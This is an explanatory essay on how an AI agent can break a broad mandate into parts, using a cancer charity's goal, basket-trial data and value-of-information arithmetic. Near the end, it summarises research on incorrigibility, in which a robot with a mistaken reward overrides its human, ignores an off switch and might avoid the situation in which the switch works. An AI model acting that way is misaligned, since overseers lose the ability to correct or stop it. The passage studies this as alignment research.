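# How an AI agent should handle a broad goal that is really a bundle of different problems

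## Broad mandates and their parts

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps. It searches for information, writes and runs code, operates other software and, in some settings, spends money. Some goals are single problems. For example, "Fix the bug that crashes the login page" has one test of success, which anyone can run. Other goals, such as "Find new treatments for cancer", group many problems under one name. Cancer is a large family of diseases, and a drug that shrinks one sort of tumour often does nothing to another. The person who set the goal could also have had any of several outcomes in mind.

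How an agent should handle such a goal is partly a question for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The same question arose long before language models existed, in fields such as automated planning, the management of drug research, and requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system has to do.

The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The term comes from economics, where the "principal-agent problem" is the risk of handing a task to someone who has motives of their own. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies that problem to AI systems that hand work to each other and to people. Even an agent with no motives of its own can mishandle a broad goal, for example by spending the whole budget on the wrong disease.

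The *mandate* is the goal as the principal stated it, together with the authority and limits that came with it. A *subgoal* is a narrower goal that the agent adopts because it expects that reaching it will help to fulfil the mandate, though this prediction may be wrong. The subgoals that an agent chooses for a mandate, with their order and dependencies, make up a *decomposition*. *Recomposition* is combining the results into an answer to the mandate. This step is easy to forget. For example, an agent could write good reports on ten tumours without working out what to fund. A *bundle* is a mandate whose parts differ in their tests of success, their methods or the people they benefit, so that no single solution covers them. A mandate can be large without being a bundle. For example, every page of a very long manual can be translated by the same method and judged by the same test.

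### A charity, a budget and one sentence

Suppose a cancer charity gives an agent a fixed budget and the instruction "find new treatments for cancer". The agent may read the literature, analyse data and commission laboratory work until the money runs out. Staff see its progress reports but do not approve each step, and nobody has written down what else the charity wants. A reasonable person could defend at least three readings of the instruction.

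If the charity wants to help the most patients, the agent should start with common cancers, such as breast, lung, bowel and prostate cancer, because even a modest improvement there would reach many people. Much of the work would be finding better combinations and schedules of drugs that hospitals already use, and running large trials to compare them. But companies and governments already fund research on these cancers heavily, so the charity's money might only pay for work that would have happened anyway.

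Or the charity may want to help people with rare cancers that everyone else neglects. Success would then mean creating a treatment where none existed before. The agent would first list cancers with few patients and no good treatments, then look for the patients, perhaps by persuading hospitals to pool tissue samples and records. Trials would have to be small, which changes the statistics as well as the cost.

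On the third reading, the charity wants one approved drug as soon as possible, maybe because its donors have waited years for a visible result. The agent would rank candidates by how close they are to regulatory approval, and would probably favour drugs that doctors already prescribe for another illness, since much of the safety evidence already exists. It would hardly matter which cancer the drug treats. Most of the effort would go into trial design, manufacturing and paperwork rather than discovery.

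The value of a find depends on how the agent reads the goal. Suppose it finds that an old heart drug slows the growth of a rare bone tumour in cell cultures. This is a strong lead for a charity that cares about neglected diseases, and may be the best lead for one that wants a drug approved quickly, but it matters little to a charity that wants to help as many patients as possible. Now suppose the agent finds a dosing schedule that might add a few months of life in lung cancer. This would be very valuable to the charity that wants to help the most patients, but of no use to the one that wants a drug approved. Which find deserves the money depends on what the charity wants, and the agent can't learn that from more biological research.

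### AND-splits and OR-splits

A goal can split into subgoals in two basic ways. In an *AND-split*, the agent must achieve every subgoal. To start a clinical trial, for example, it needs a supply of the drug, an ethics committee's approval and patients willing to enrol. In an *OR-split*, achieving any one subgoal is enough. To get the supply, the agent can buy the drug from its manufacturer or pay a contract laboratory to make it.

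An agent has to know which kind of split it is dealing with, because that determines how the parts' chances of success combine. If an AND-split has three independent parts, each with an 80% chance of success, the whole succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. An OR-split with three independent alternatives has almost the same chance of success, 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 49%, even if each alternative has only a 20% chance of working.

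A chain of necessary steps and a set of independent long shots call for opposite management. One failure in the chain sinks the plan, so it makes sense to try the riskiest step early and stop funding the rest if it fails. Long shots usually fail, and the first success makes further spending on the others pointless. This reasoning depends on the long shots being independent. Three candidate drugs that all rest on the same mistaken theory of the tumour are closer to one long shot than to three.

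Real plans nest OR-splits and AND-splits. A search for one approvable drug is an OR-split over candidates, since only one has to succeed, but each candidate needs laboratory results, safety data and trials, which together form an AND-split.

The charity's mandate fits this scheme only on the third reading, where the first approval finishes the job. If the aim is to help the most patients, the value of the parts adds up, so a good treatment for bowel cancer is worth having whatever happens in lung cancer, but it does not complete the mandate. An agent that treated the mandate as an OR-split would stop after its first success and truthfully report that it had found a treatment for cancer, though the charity wanted far more. An agent that treated it as an AND-split would spread the money thinly over every tumour type, because it could not call the mandate fulfilled until it had a treatment for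 each one.

### Several meanings, missing facts, several problems

People tend to call any goal like the charity's "vague", and the word covers three difficulties with different remedies.

An instruction is *ambiguous* when it has more than one meaning. "New treatment" may mean a molecule that nobody has made before, or it may include a new use for an old drug. An instruction is *underspecified* when it leaves out information the agent needs to carry it out as intended. The charity did not say whether it will pay for animal experiments or whether patients abroad count. The agent can resolve either problem by getting the answer, which might be in the charity's founding documents, so it may not need to ask.

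Clarifying a mandate that bundles several problems does not turn them into one. Suppose the charity answers every question, and the mandate now reads, "Find a treatment for each of these five rare cancers, for patients in this country, by any lawful method, with equal weight on each." Nothing is left to clarify, but the agent still has five problems, each with its own test of success, so it should split the mandate into those five.

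Researchers distinguish ambiguity from underspecification in different ways. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a method for removing details from long agent tasks to see what happens, treats them as separate types. There, an ambiguous request has several valid interpretations, each with a potentially complete answer, while an underspecified one lacks something critical (a goal, a constraint, an input or some context) and has no solution until the agent obtains it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts ambiguous and missing information as two forms of underspecification. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) treats ambiguity as a property of the language and underspecification as a property of the request together with its context, so the same words can be underspecified in one setting and adequate in another. This last view suits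 the charity best. If its founding documents limit it to childhood cancers, the word "cancer" is still just as broad, but the agent has much less to guess.

Huang and colleagues found that missing information lowered agents' success rate more than ambiguous information did. They took 48 computer tasks and wrote six incomplete versions of each, making the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. One complete task was to count the lines in a file. The ambiguous version was to produce a suitable summary, and the version with the goal missing named the file without saying what to produce. The result held for all three kinds of content across 20,160 runs, which included the complete versions.

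But nobody answered the agents' questions in those runs, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask usually hadn't finished the task. When Huang and colleagues estimated how agents would have done with full answers, the order for goals reversed, and agents did better with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one. The estimate is generous, since it assumes that an agent with its answer performs as well as one that had the complete task from the start. An observation by Pu and colleagues would explain the reversal. Vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to confident wrong assumptions, whereas an outright gap could be easier for them to notice. "Find new treatments for cancer" reads like a complete instruction, so I expect it to be more dangerous than one that is visibly incomplete.

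Principals may leave things out of a goal because people often find out what they want by looking at what they get. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an agent that writes research reports. In 176 of the 203 cases where a researcher rewrote a question after seeing an answer, the final question contained information that the first one lacked, most often the scope, such as a period, place or population. Three people are a small sample, and additions are most likely in cases where someone rewrote the question, but the pattern is familiar from ordinary life. The charity may discover that it cares about rare cancers only when it reads a plan that ignores them.

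Pu, Huang and their colleagues tested how agents handle ambiguity and gaps, but not how they handle a clear mandate that contains several problems. Both groups began with a complete task and removed something from it, so putting the missing piece back restores one task with one reference answer.

### Longer work, less supervision

When an AI system produced one reply at a time, misreading a request wasted only that reply, because the user saw the mistake and tried again. An agent that works for days can do a lot of work based on a misreading before anyone checks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly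 half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for delegated tasks that agents finish without help. Between March and November, the share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. Some of the rise may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate.

Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a developer guide to agents that run indefinitely without direct supervision. These agents sleep until an event wakes them, do some work, save what they need and go back to sleep. Such an agent could run the charity's programme for months.

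The word "well-defined" is an important qualification in OpenAI's announcement. People at the company still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and there is evidence that agents are weaker at that part. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had models design new evaluations, and that its researchers scored them and found none useful. Designing an evaluation is a different job from dividing up a cancer programme, but in both the agent has to decide what is worth doing, with no automatic test to correct it. So an agent may be able to make a lot of progress on a subgoal and still be poor at choosing which subgoals to pursue.

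### What the agent has to decide

The agent has to decide whether to ask what the charity meant by its sentence, how to split the mandate into subgoals, and how to allocate the budget among them. It doesn't have to make these decisions in that order. Drafting a rough split for each of the three readings takes little work and shows the agent where the readings lead to different spending, which is where a question would be useful. The agent may also need to go back to the charity while allocating the budget, if two subgoals are compatible in the plan but there is only enough money for one.

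For each of these decisions, the agent should check whether achieving all the subgoals would give the charity what it wanted. An agent could competently complete a set of literature reviews, a ranked list of molecules and a laboratory contract without bringing a treatment any closer to a patient.

Who can carry out the check depends on who divided the goal. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish "atomic execution", in which an agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, from "open-ended delegation", in which it has the authority to break up the objective and pursue its own subgoals. A principal who hands out narrow tasks has already made the plan and can compare each result with it. The charity has handed over the planning as well as the work, so its staff must judge a plan they did not write. Tomašev and colleagues point out that checking the outcome in this field is also slow and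 expensive.

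## How to tell that one goal contains several problems

An agent can test whether a goal contains several problems by imagining that one part is finished and checking what remains. Fixing a login bug is a single problem because nothing remains once the bug is fixed. Translating a long manual is also a single problem, since finishing one chapter leaves only more of the same work. Curing cancer is a bundle, because a perfect drug for bowel cancer would leave lung cancer almost entirely unsolved. The agent needs candidate parts to run this test, so it should first draft a rough list and then compare the items in pairs.

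### What to compare

The agent can usually learn most from how success would be measured. For each part of the goal, it can write down which result would count as success and who could confirm it. No single figure could track progress on both a new dosing schedule for lung cancer and a first drug for a rare bone tumour. The dosing schedule succeeds if patients on it live longer than patients on the old one, which takes a large trial to establish. The bone tumour has too few patients for such a trial, so doctors may have to judge the drug by whether tumours shrink in a handful of people.

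Parts of a goal can share a measure, such as tumour shrinkage, and still benefit different people. They can also need different methods, as when one part requires inventing a molecule and another requires getting an old drug approved for a new use.

Causes and deadlines are weaker evidence of whether a goal contains several problems. A shared cause suggests that one treatment may work for two diseases, but somebody has to check. Tasks with different deadlines can belong to the same problem, as when an ethics application due in March and a trial that ends in three years are both part of developing the same drug. The agent still needs separate schedules for them, or the urgent work may keep displacing the slow work.

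The agent also has to ask whether progress on one part helps or harms another. A tissue bank for one rare sarcoma might supply samples for research on a second. Joining a trial of one drug might make patients ineligible for a trial of the next. A strong effect of either kind is a reason to plan the two parts together, even if each needs its own test of success.

Comparing the outcomes of repeated runs can reveal that an instruction is ambiguous, but it may not reveal that a goal contains several problems, because every run could make the same mistake, such as treating cancer as one disease.

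### Where to cut

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon used heat flow in an imagined building to offer a way to think about where one part ends and another begins. The building's outer walls let no heat through, the walls between rooms insulate well, and the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate poorly. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room even out in a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

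Simon called a system like this *nearly decomposable*. Each component behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Once temperatures have evened out among the cubicles in each room, one thermometer per room is therefore enough to follow the building. The heat flows can be written as a matrix in which the entry r<sub>ij</sub> is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference between them. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large entries fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and no entry outside the blocks exceeds some small number ε.

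An agent can draw up a similar matrix for its own tasks. Suppose the charity's agent is considering laboratory work and a trial for each of two cancers. It scores each pair from 0 to 10 by how much a surprise in one task would change what it should do in the other. These scores are invented:

| | Bone lab | Bone trial | Lung lab | Lung trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bone lab** | – | 9 | 1 | 0 |
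| **Bone trial** | 9 | – | 0 | 1 |
| **Lung lab** | 1 | 0 | – | 8 |
| **Lung trial** | 0 | 1 | 8 | – |

If the agent divides the goal by disease, the strong links (9 and 8) stay inside the parts, and the links between the parts add up to only 2, counting each pair once. If it divides the goal by activity, with both laboratories in one part and both trials in the other, the links between the parts add up to 17. The people running the trials would then constantly be waiting for news from the laboratories, even though this division would look just as tidy on an organisation chart.

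The scores can change as the agent learns more. If both tumours turn out to have the same mutation and both laboratories are testing the same drug, the link between the laboratories might rise from 1 to 7. Cutting by disease is still better, since 8 points cross the boundary instead of 17, but the parts are no longer nearly independent. The agent should then have the laboratories exchange results as they go instead of waiting for final reports.

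Simon noted that most industries interact strongly with only a few others, but consumption has strong links to most of the economy. The charity's budget similarly links its programmes, because money spent on one cancer can't be spent on another. The charity therefore has to set the programmes' budgets together, even if the work on each can be done separately.

Simon's example of a safe shows how much work dividing a problem well can save. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the average falls to about 500. But this works only because each dial has its own reliable test and turning one doesn't disturb the others. Tests in drug research are less reliable than clicks, since a drug that kills tumour cells in a dish may do nothing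 for a patient.

Simon warned that near-decomposability is a strong property that very few conceivable systems have, though it is common in nature. The proof behind it also concerns systems that obey equations like those for heat flow, whereas the agent's matrix is a set of guesses. The matrix is mainly useful for writing those guesses down so that a cancer specialist can correct them.

### When stating the problem settles part of the answer

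The matrix doesn't help if people disagree about what the problem is. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described such problems in 1973 and called them "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil. They contrasted the problems of social policy with the "tame" problems of science and engineering. *Wicked problems* (Lönngren and van Poeck, 2020), a review of the literature that followed, lists the ten features Rittel and Webber gave. For example, a wicked problem has no definitive formulation and no point at which the work is complete, and its solutions are good or bad rather than true or false.

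The lack of a definitive formulation matters most here, because how someone explains a problem suggests a remedy. A charity that blames cancer deaths on a lack of good drugs will look for drugs. If it blames late diagnosis, it will pay for screening, and if it blames the cost of existing drugs, it will campaign about prices. All of these explanations can be true at once, so the charity can't choose between them on biology alone. If it asks an agent to "find new treatments for cancer", it has already left out screening and prices. The agent should respect that choice, though it could tell the charity if it finds strong evidence that screening would save more lives.

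The main criticism of Rittel and Webber is that problems don't fall into two classes. Turnbull and Hoppe (2018), in *Problematizing ‘wickedness’*, replace the division with a scale. They argue that a problem is harder to settle when the people inquiring into it are further apart in their ideas, interests and institutions. Practitioners make progress by opening some sub-questions and closing others until they have partial answers they can act on. Peters and Tarpey (2019), in *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, surveyed policy experts, who thought few if any problems had all the features of wickedness. A paper summarised by ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, adds the practical objection that it is hard to know where to start on a problem that looks like one intractable mass.

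The critics' view fits the charity better. A trial can answer whether a drug shrinks a tumour. But whether patients with neglected cancers should get more weight than their numbers alone would give them is a question about values, and the charity's trustees may disagree on it. Both questions belong to the same mandate, so the agent should look for Rittel and Webber's features in each part instead of applying one label to the whole. It can then work on the parts that have clear tests and refer the others to the charity.

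### Cutting cancer by organ, mutation or stage

Doctors have long classified cancers by the organ where they start. Researchers can also group tumours by mutation, the genetic fault that drives their growth, because a drug that blocks the fault might work wherever the tumour is. Or they can group them by stage, how far the disease has spread, because a surgeon can often remove an early tumour, while a cancer that has spread usually needs drugs that reach the whole body. These groupings don't match, so two patients with lung cancer may have different mutations, and one of them may share a mutation with someone who has bowel cancer.

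Grouping by mutation would greatly simplify the charity's mandate if all tumours with the same mutation responded to the same drug. *Vemurafenib in Multiple Nonmelanoma Cancers with BRAF V600 Mutations* (Hyman, Puzanov and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of one such group. A V600 mutation in the BRAF gene keeps a growth signal switched on. About half of melanomas, a type of skin cancer, have such a mutation. The drug vemurafenib blocks the faulty protein, and about half of melanoma patients with the most common form of the mutation respond to it. Many other cancers have V600 mutations too, but often in fewer than 5% of cases, which makes a separate trial for each cancer difficult.

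Hyman and colleagues therefore ran a "basket" trial, which admits patients with a shared mutation whatever organ their cancer started in. They treated 122 patients at 23 centres, with no control group. They planned six cohorts for named cancers and a seventh for all others. As patients enrolled, they added two cohorts and moved patients from cohorts that stayed too small into the "all others" group. The main measure was the share of patients with a response at week eight, which for solid tumours meant that their combined diameter had shrunk by at least 30%. The researchers considered a response rate of 15% low, 45% high, and 35% modest but still a sign that the drug worked.

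The best responses by the time of the analysis differed widely between cohorts:

| Cohort | Treatment | Patients responding | Rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdheim–Chester disease or Langerhans'-cell histiocytosis (two related rare diseases) | Vemurafenib | 6 of 14 | 43% (18–71) |
| Non-small-cell lung cancer | Vemurafenib | 8 of 19 | 42% (20–67) |
| Anaplastic thyroid cancer | Vemurafenib | 2 of 7 | 29% (4–71) |
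| Bile duct cancer | Vemurafenib | 1 of 8 | 12% (under 1–53) |
| Colorectal (bowel) cancer | Vemurafenib and cetuximab | 1 of 26 | 4% (under 1–20) |
| Colorectal (bowel) cancer | Vemurafenib | 0 of 10 | 0% |

The difference between lung and bowel cancer is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true response rate in bowel cancer were 42%, as in the lung cohort, the chance of seeing no responses in ten patients would be 0.58 to the tenth power, or about 0.4%. Later results were similar. *Efficacy of Vemurafenib in Patients With Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer* reports a response rate of 37.1% in the trial's enlarged lung cohort of 62 patients. The review *BRAFV600E-mutant metastatic NSCLC* lists response rates of 0%, 5% and 11% for single drugs of this type in three other small studies of bowel cancer. The thyroid and bile duct cohorts were too small to show much.

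Laboratory work suggested that bowel cancer was different because its cells respond to a BRAF-blocking drug by activating EGFR, another protein that drives growth. Hyman and colleagues changed the trial so that further bowel cancer patients also received cetuximab, which blocks EGFR. Only one of 26 responded, but 12 of the 27 patients treated had already taken an EGFR-blocking drug, which may have lowered the response rate. A different BRAF drug, encorafenib, given with cetuximab, later produced responses in 19.5% of 220 patients. The shared mutation was a useful starting point in bowel cancer, but researchers still had to find a separate treatment.

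*BRAF-targeted therapy in non-melanomatous BRAF-mutant tumours* (Lefkovits, McLean and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies with 3,141 patients and similarly concluded that BRAF drugs work in many cancers, but how well depends on the tissue and on which drugs doctors combine. Even tumours in the same organ with the same mutation may pose more than one problem. In one study of gliomas, a family of brain tumours, the same pair of drugs produced responses in 69% of patients with slower-growing, low-grade tumours and 33% of those with high-grade ones.

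Dabrafenib and trametinib still have accelerated approval as a combination in the United States for metastatic tumours with the BRAF V600E mutation, and the approval is not limited to one organ. The right grouping depends on the decision. An agent choosing which drugs to investigate could sensibly group tumours by mutation, but to predict who will benefit it would also need to separate them by organ, and sometimes by grade. The basket trial did both by using one protocol for all patients and counting results separately for each cancer.

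### Splitting too much

An agent that splits a goal too finely can miss a cause that several parts share. Greka (2026) argues in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology* that this has happened with genetic diseases. Mutations in more than 8,000 genes cause such diseases, and fewer than 5% of the known mutations have a treatment. Greka blames this partly on small teams that each work on one gene and one disease. Few of their discoveries reach patients, and each disease has too few patients to interest drug companies.

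Greka's example began with a family that had suffered kidney failure for generations. Her team found that a malformed protein was building up in the patients' cells because a molecule called a cargo receptor held on to it. They then found that the same receptors were involved in diseases of other organs, including forms of blindness and liver failure. A team that studied only the kidney disease would have had no reason to look for this connection. Greka, who leads the work, estimates that drugs aimed at this system could eventually treat more than fifty diseases, but the drug candidate has so far been tested only in human cells and mice.

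Splitting a goal too finely also wastes money on duplicate work. If the charity's agent opened a separate project for each of twenty rare tumours, and six of the projects considered the same old heart drug, it could pay for the same safety review six times. Before it starts work, the agent should check which projects share drugs, mechanisms or data. It can then do the shared work once and keep a separate test of success for each tumour.

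### Merging too much

An agent that merges separate problems may report an average that hides a failure. Across the five cohorts in the table that received vemurafenib alone, 17 of 58 patients (29%) responded. This is well above the 15% the researchers considered low, yet none of the ten bowel cancer patients responded. Someone who saw only the combined figure might give the drug to the next bowel cancer patient.

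Merging can also steer the agent's choice of plan. Suppose the charity serves 900 people with common cancers and 100 with rare ones, and its agent compares three plans by the share of patients who respond to treatment:

| | Common cancers (900 people) | Rare cancers (100 people) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40% | 5% | 36.5% |
| Plan A | 45% | 5% | 41.0% |
| Plan B | 40% | 35% | 39.5% |
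| Plan C | 46% | 0% | 41.4% |

An agent that looks only at the last column will choose plan C, which takes away the few responses that people with rare cancers have now. It will rank plan B last, even though plan B multiplies their response rate by seven. The last column is the right measure if the charity wants to help as many patients as possible, but plan C is the worst of the three if the goal is to help neglected patients. The agent should therefore show the charity the separate columns before settling on an average.

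Small groups make it harder to keep every part separate. The vemurafenib trial was meant to have 13 patients per cohort but had only seven with thyroid cancer, too few for a precise estimate. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* uses this trial to study statistical methods between merging and splitting, in which the estimate for a small group is based partly on results from other groups. Borrowing from the lung cohort would raise the thyroid estimate of 29%, and borrowing from the bowel cohort would lower it, so statisticians still have to decide which cancers are similar enough to borrow from.

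## When a clarifying question is worth its cost

An agent that has found several problems in a mandate still has to decide whether to ask the principal about them or get on with the work. Asking interrupts staff and may delay the work until they reply, and a charity that gets a question every hour will lose confidence in the agent. If the agent guesses instead, it may spend money on the wrong thing. In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out how to weigh asking against guessing, using a quantity called the *value of information*.

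### The value of an answer

Suppose the agent can choose among several plans and has a belief b, which assigns a probability to each thing the principal might want. Let V(b) be the expected value of the best plan under that belief. If the agent asks a question q and receives the answer y, its belief changes to b<sub>y</sub> and it can choose again. The value of the question is

VoI(q) = Σ<sub>y</sub> P(y) · V(b<sub>y</sub>) − V(b)

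The value of a clarifying question is the expected value of the best plan chosen after the answer, minus the expected value of the best plan chosen now. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model estimate both values, and their agent asks only if the difference exceeds the cost of the question.

To keep the charity example small, suppose "find new treatments for cancer" has only two possible readings, and the agent has scored two plans under each. The numbers are illustrative.

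| | "Most patients" (probability 0.7) | "Neglected cancers" (probability 0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: better drug schedules for common cancers | 10 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Plan B: first treatments for rare cancers | 3 | 9 | 4.8 |
| Ask first, then choose the better plan | 10 | 9 | 9.7 |

An agent that has to act now should choose plan A, which yields 7.6. If it learns the right reading first, it can expect 9.7, so a perfect answer is worth 2.1. All of this value comes from the 30% of cases in which the answer makes the agent switch from plan A to plan B and gain 7 points.

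The agent has to measure the cost of asking in the same units as the value of the answer. If each point is worth £50,000 to the charity, the answer is worth £105,000, and even a long meeting of the trustees would cost far less. A question that could redirect the whole budget is therefore almost always worth asking. The calculation is more useful for deciding whether to ask the twentieth question, which might affect only one small contract.

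If asking takes no time or effort, the answer can't make the agent's decision worse on average, because the agent could ignore it and keep its original plan. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove this for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly and has the same options before and after the answer. Each plan's expected value is a linear function of the agent's belief, so the value of the best plan is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. Because the updated beliefs, averaged over the possible answers, equal the original belief, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the average value of the best plan after the answer is at least the value of the best plan before it. Waiting for an answer can remove options, for example if a trial the charity could have joined stops enrolling, and then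 the proof no longer applies.

### When asking stops paying

Under either reading, the wrong plan scores 7 points lower than the right one (10 − 3 or 9 − 2). If p is the probability that "most patients" is the correct reading, a perfect answer to a clarifying question therefore raises the expected score by 7 times the smaller of p and 1 − p. If asking the question subtracts 1 point, the agent should ask only if p is between about 0.14 and 0.86.

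Answers can also be wrong, for example when the person who replies is a new employee guessing what the trustees want. Suppose the reply is correct with probability r, whichever reading is true. An agent that follows it can expect 9.7 if it is correct and 2.7 if not, which averages 2.7 + 7r. This beats the 7.6 from acting now only if r is above 0.7, so in this example an answer helps only if it is more reliable than the agent's own best guess.

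| Probability of "most patients" | Answer always correct | Correct 90% of the time | Correct 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

So if asking a question loses the agent 1 point and p is 0.7, the agent should ask someone who is right 90% of the time, but not someone who is right 80% of the time.

A truthful answer can also mislead if the agent is wrong about which answers the person could have given. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because the better-value packet is out of sight. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. The paper also shows that in extreme cases this kind of mistake can lead the robot to infer the opposite of the truth. The charity's agent would risk the same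 mistake if it asked, "Should we start with lung or breast cancer?" A trustee who cares about rare cancers might pick one of the two to be helpful, and the agent would become more confident in the wrong interpretation.

A good compromise also makes asking less valuable. If a third plan were worth 9 under the first reading and 8 under the second, the agent could expect 8.7 without asking, and a perfect answer would add only 1.

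Many agents use a simpler rule that ignores the stakes: they ask whenever their confidence falls below some threshold. Dong and colleagues compared this rule with calculating the value of information in guessing games, where an agent could ask questions before naming one of 100 animals for a reward of 1, or one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10. With the same penalty per question in both games, the agent that calculated the value of information kept asking about diseases for several rounds after the threshold rule would have stopped.

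With Gemini 2.5 Flash, that agent beat the best tuned alternatives at the three lowest of five penalties per question. At the highest penalty it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. The rule relies on the agent's own estimates. If those were accurate, it wouldn't lose points on average by asking, so the model had probably overestimated what it would learn. Dong and colleagues also found that models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

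Some methods instead reward an agent for reducing its uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains agents to ask questions that narrow down the user's goal. This works well when every detail of the goal affects the next action, but a mandate contains many details that don't. If plan A covers both lung and bowel cancer, learning which one the charity prefers reduces uncertainty without changing the plan. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two approaches on ambiguous questions, using a small Llama model. The agent that valued information by its effect on the answer needed 5.6 questions to reach its best score of 0.55 out of 1, while the one that focused on reducing uncertainty asked up to nine and stayed below 0.54. The main gain was fewer questions, and the users were simulated.

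### Assistance games

The value-of-information formula assumes that the agent is trying to get the principal what the principal wants. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues built this assumption into a model that researchers now call an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ representing the human's preferences. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over it. Because the robot's reward depends on the human's true preferences, it benefits from learning what they are, and its designers don't have to add a separate goal of asking questions.

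In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Making 50 of each is worth 50 whatever the human prefers, while 90 paperclips are worth 90θ, which is better only if θ is above 5/9. If the robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, it should make 50 of each. If it could learn θ first, it would average about 67.8, so a perfect answer about θ would be worth about 17.8.

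The human also has a reason to teach the robot. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips, and the human makes two items while the robot watches. Two paperclips would be worth 0.04 more than one of each. But the robot would then probably infer a strong preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, instead of the mixture worth 50, so the human does better by making one of each. Similarly, a charity whose founder died of a rare sarcoma should tell the agent so, even if the agent doesn't ask.

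### If the agent's starting beliefs are wrong

An overconfident agent will see little value in asking. If it gives "most patients" a probability of 0.95, it will value a perfect answer at 0.35 points and won't give up 1 point to get it, even if someone who knew the charity would have put the probability at 0.5.

An agent that is wrong about its principal's goal may stay wrong even after watching what the principal does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. The shape the person wants needs the next block on the side, while the other shape allows it on the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person builds as if alone, so it considers a block on the side twice as likely under the true goal as under the other. Seeing one placed there raises the probability it gives the true goal from b to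 2b/(1 + b), which is still below one half if b was below one third. In that case, the robot builds the wrong shape whatever the person does.

Lazarski and Fisac address this by having the robot assume that the person chooses moves partly to inform it. The robot can then read the block on the side as a signal, and in the class of games they study, the person can correct the robot whatever it believed at first. The charity can correct the agent more easily because it can use words, but the agent still has to ask, or at least say what it is assuming.

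An agent can decide whether to ask without relying on probabilities by considering how much worse the result could be if it guesses wrong. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of a missing fact by its *minimax regret*, the smallest worst-case shortfall among the available plans. For the charity's two plans, this is 7 points, however confident the agent is. An agent that relied on this measure alone would also ask about far-fetched readings, so the measure works best as a second check before large or irreversible spending.

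An agent's mistake about what is valuable is more serious than a wrong probability. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot with a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. In half of those cases, or 5% overall, the robot takes an action that loses the human 50 points, whatever the human recommends. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey, because it wrongly calculates that carrying on is better. If its designers force it to obey, the human can again expect a positive result (0.9 points), unless the robot finds a way to avoid the situation in which the switch works. This is a reason for the charity to keep control of payments and be able to stop them at any time, rather than rely on the agent's uncertainty to make it defer.

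### If the principal has no settled preference

Assistance games also assume that the principal's preferences exist before anyone asks about them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that some values may be incommensurable, meaning they can't be measured on a common scale. The agent would then be trying to estimate a utility function that doesn't exist. For example, the charity's trustees may have no common scale for weighing a few extra months for thousands of people with lung cancer against a first treatment for a hundred people with a rare sarcoma. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) adds that people probably can't fully express their preferences about matters this broad.

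The charity is also made up of several people. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that impossibility theorems about voting apply when an agent serves people with different goals, and that those people may have a reason to mislead it. For example, a trustee who cares moderately about rare cancers might claim to care about nothing else to pull the compromise toward rare cancers.

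The agent doesn't need a complete utility function, though. It needs to know which of a few plans the charity will support, and the trustees can vote on that even if they had no opinion beforehand. Their decision counts because they have the authority to make it, not because it reveals a utility they already had in mind. The 0.7 in the example then becomes a probability about what the trustees would decide after thinking it over. This reply deals with the practical problem, but it doesn't show that the trustees' choice would be best for patients.

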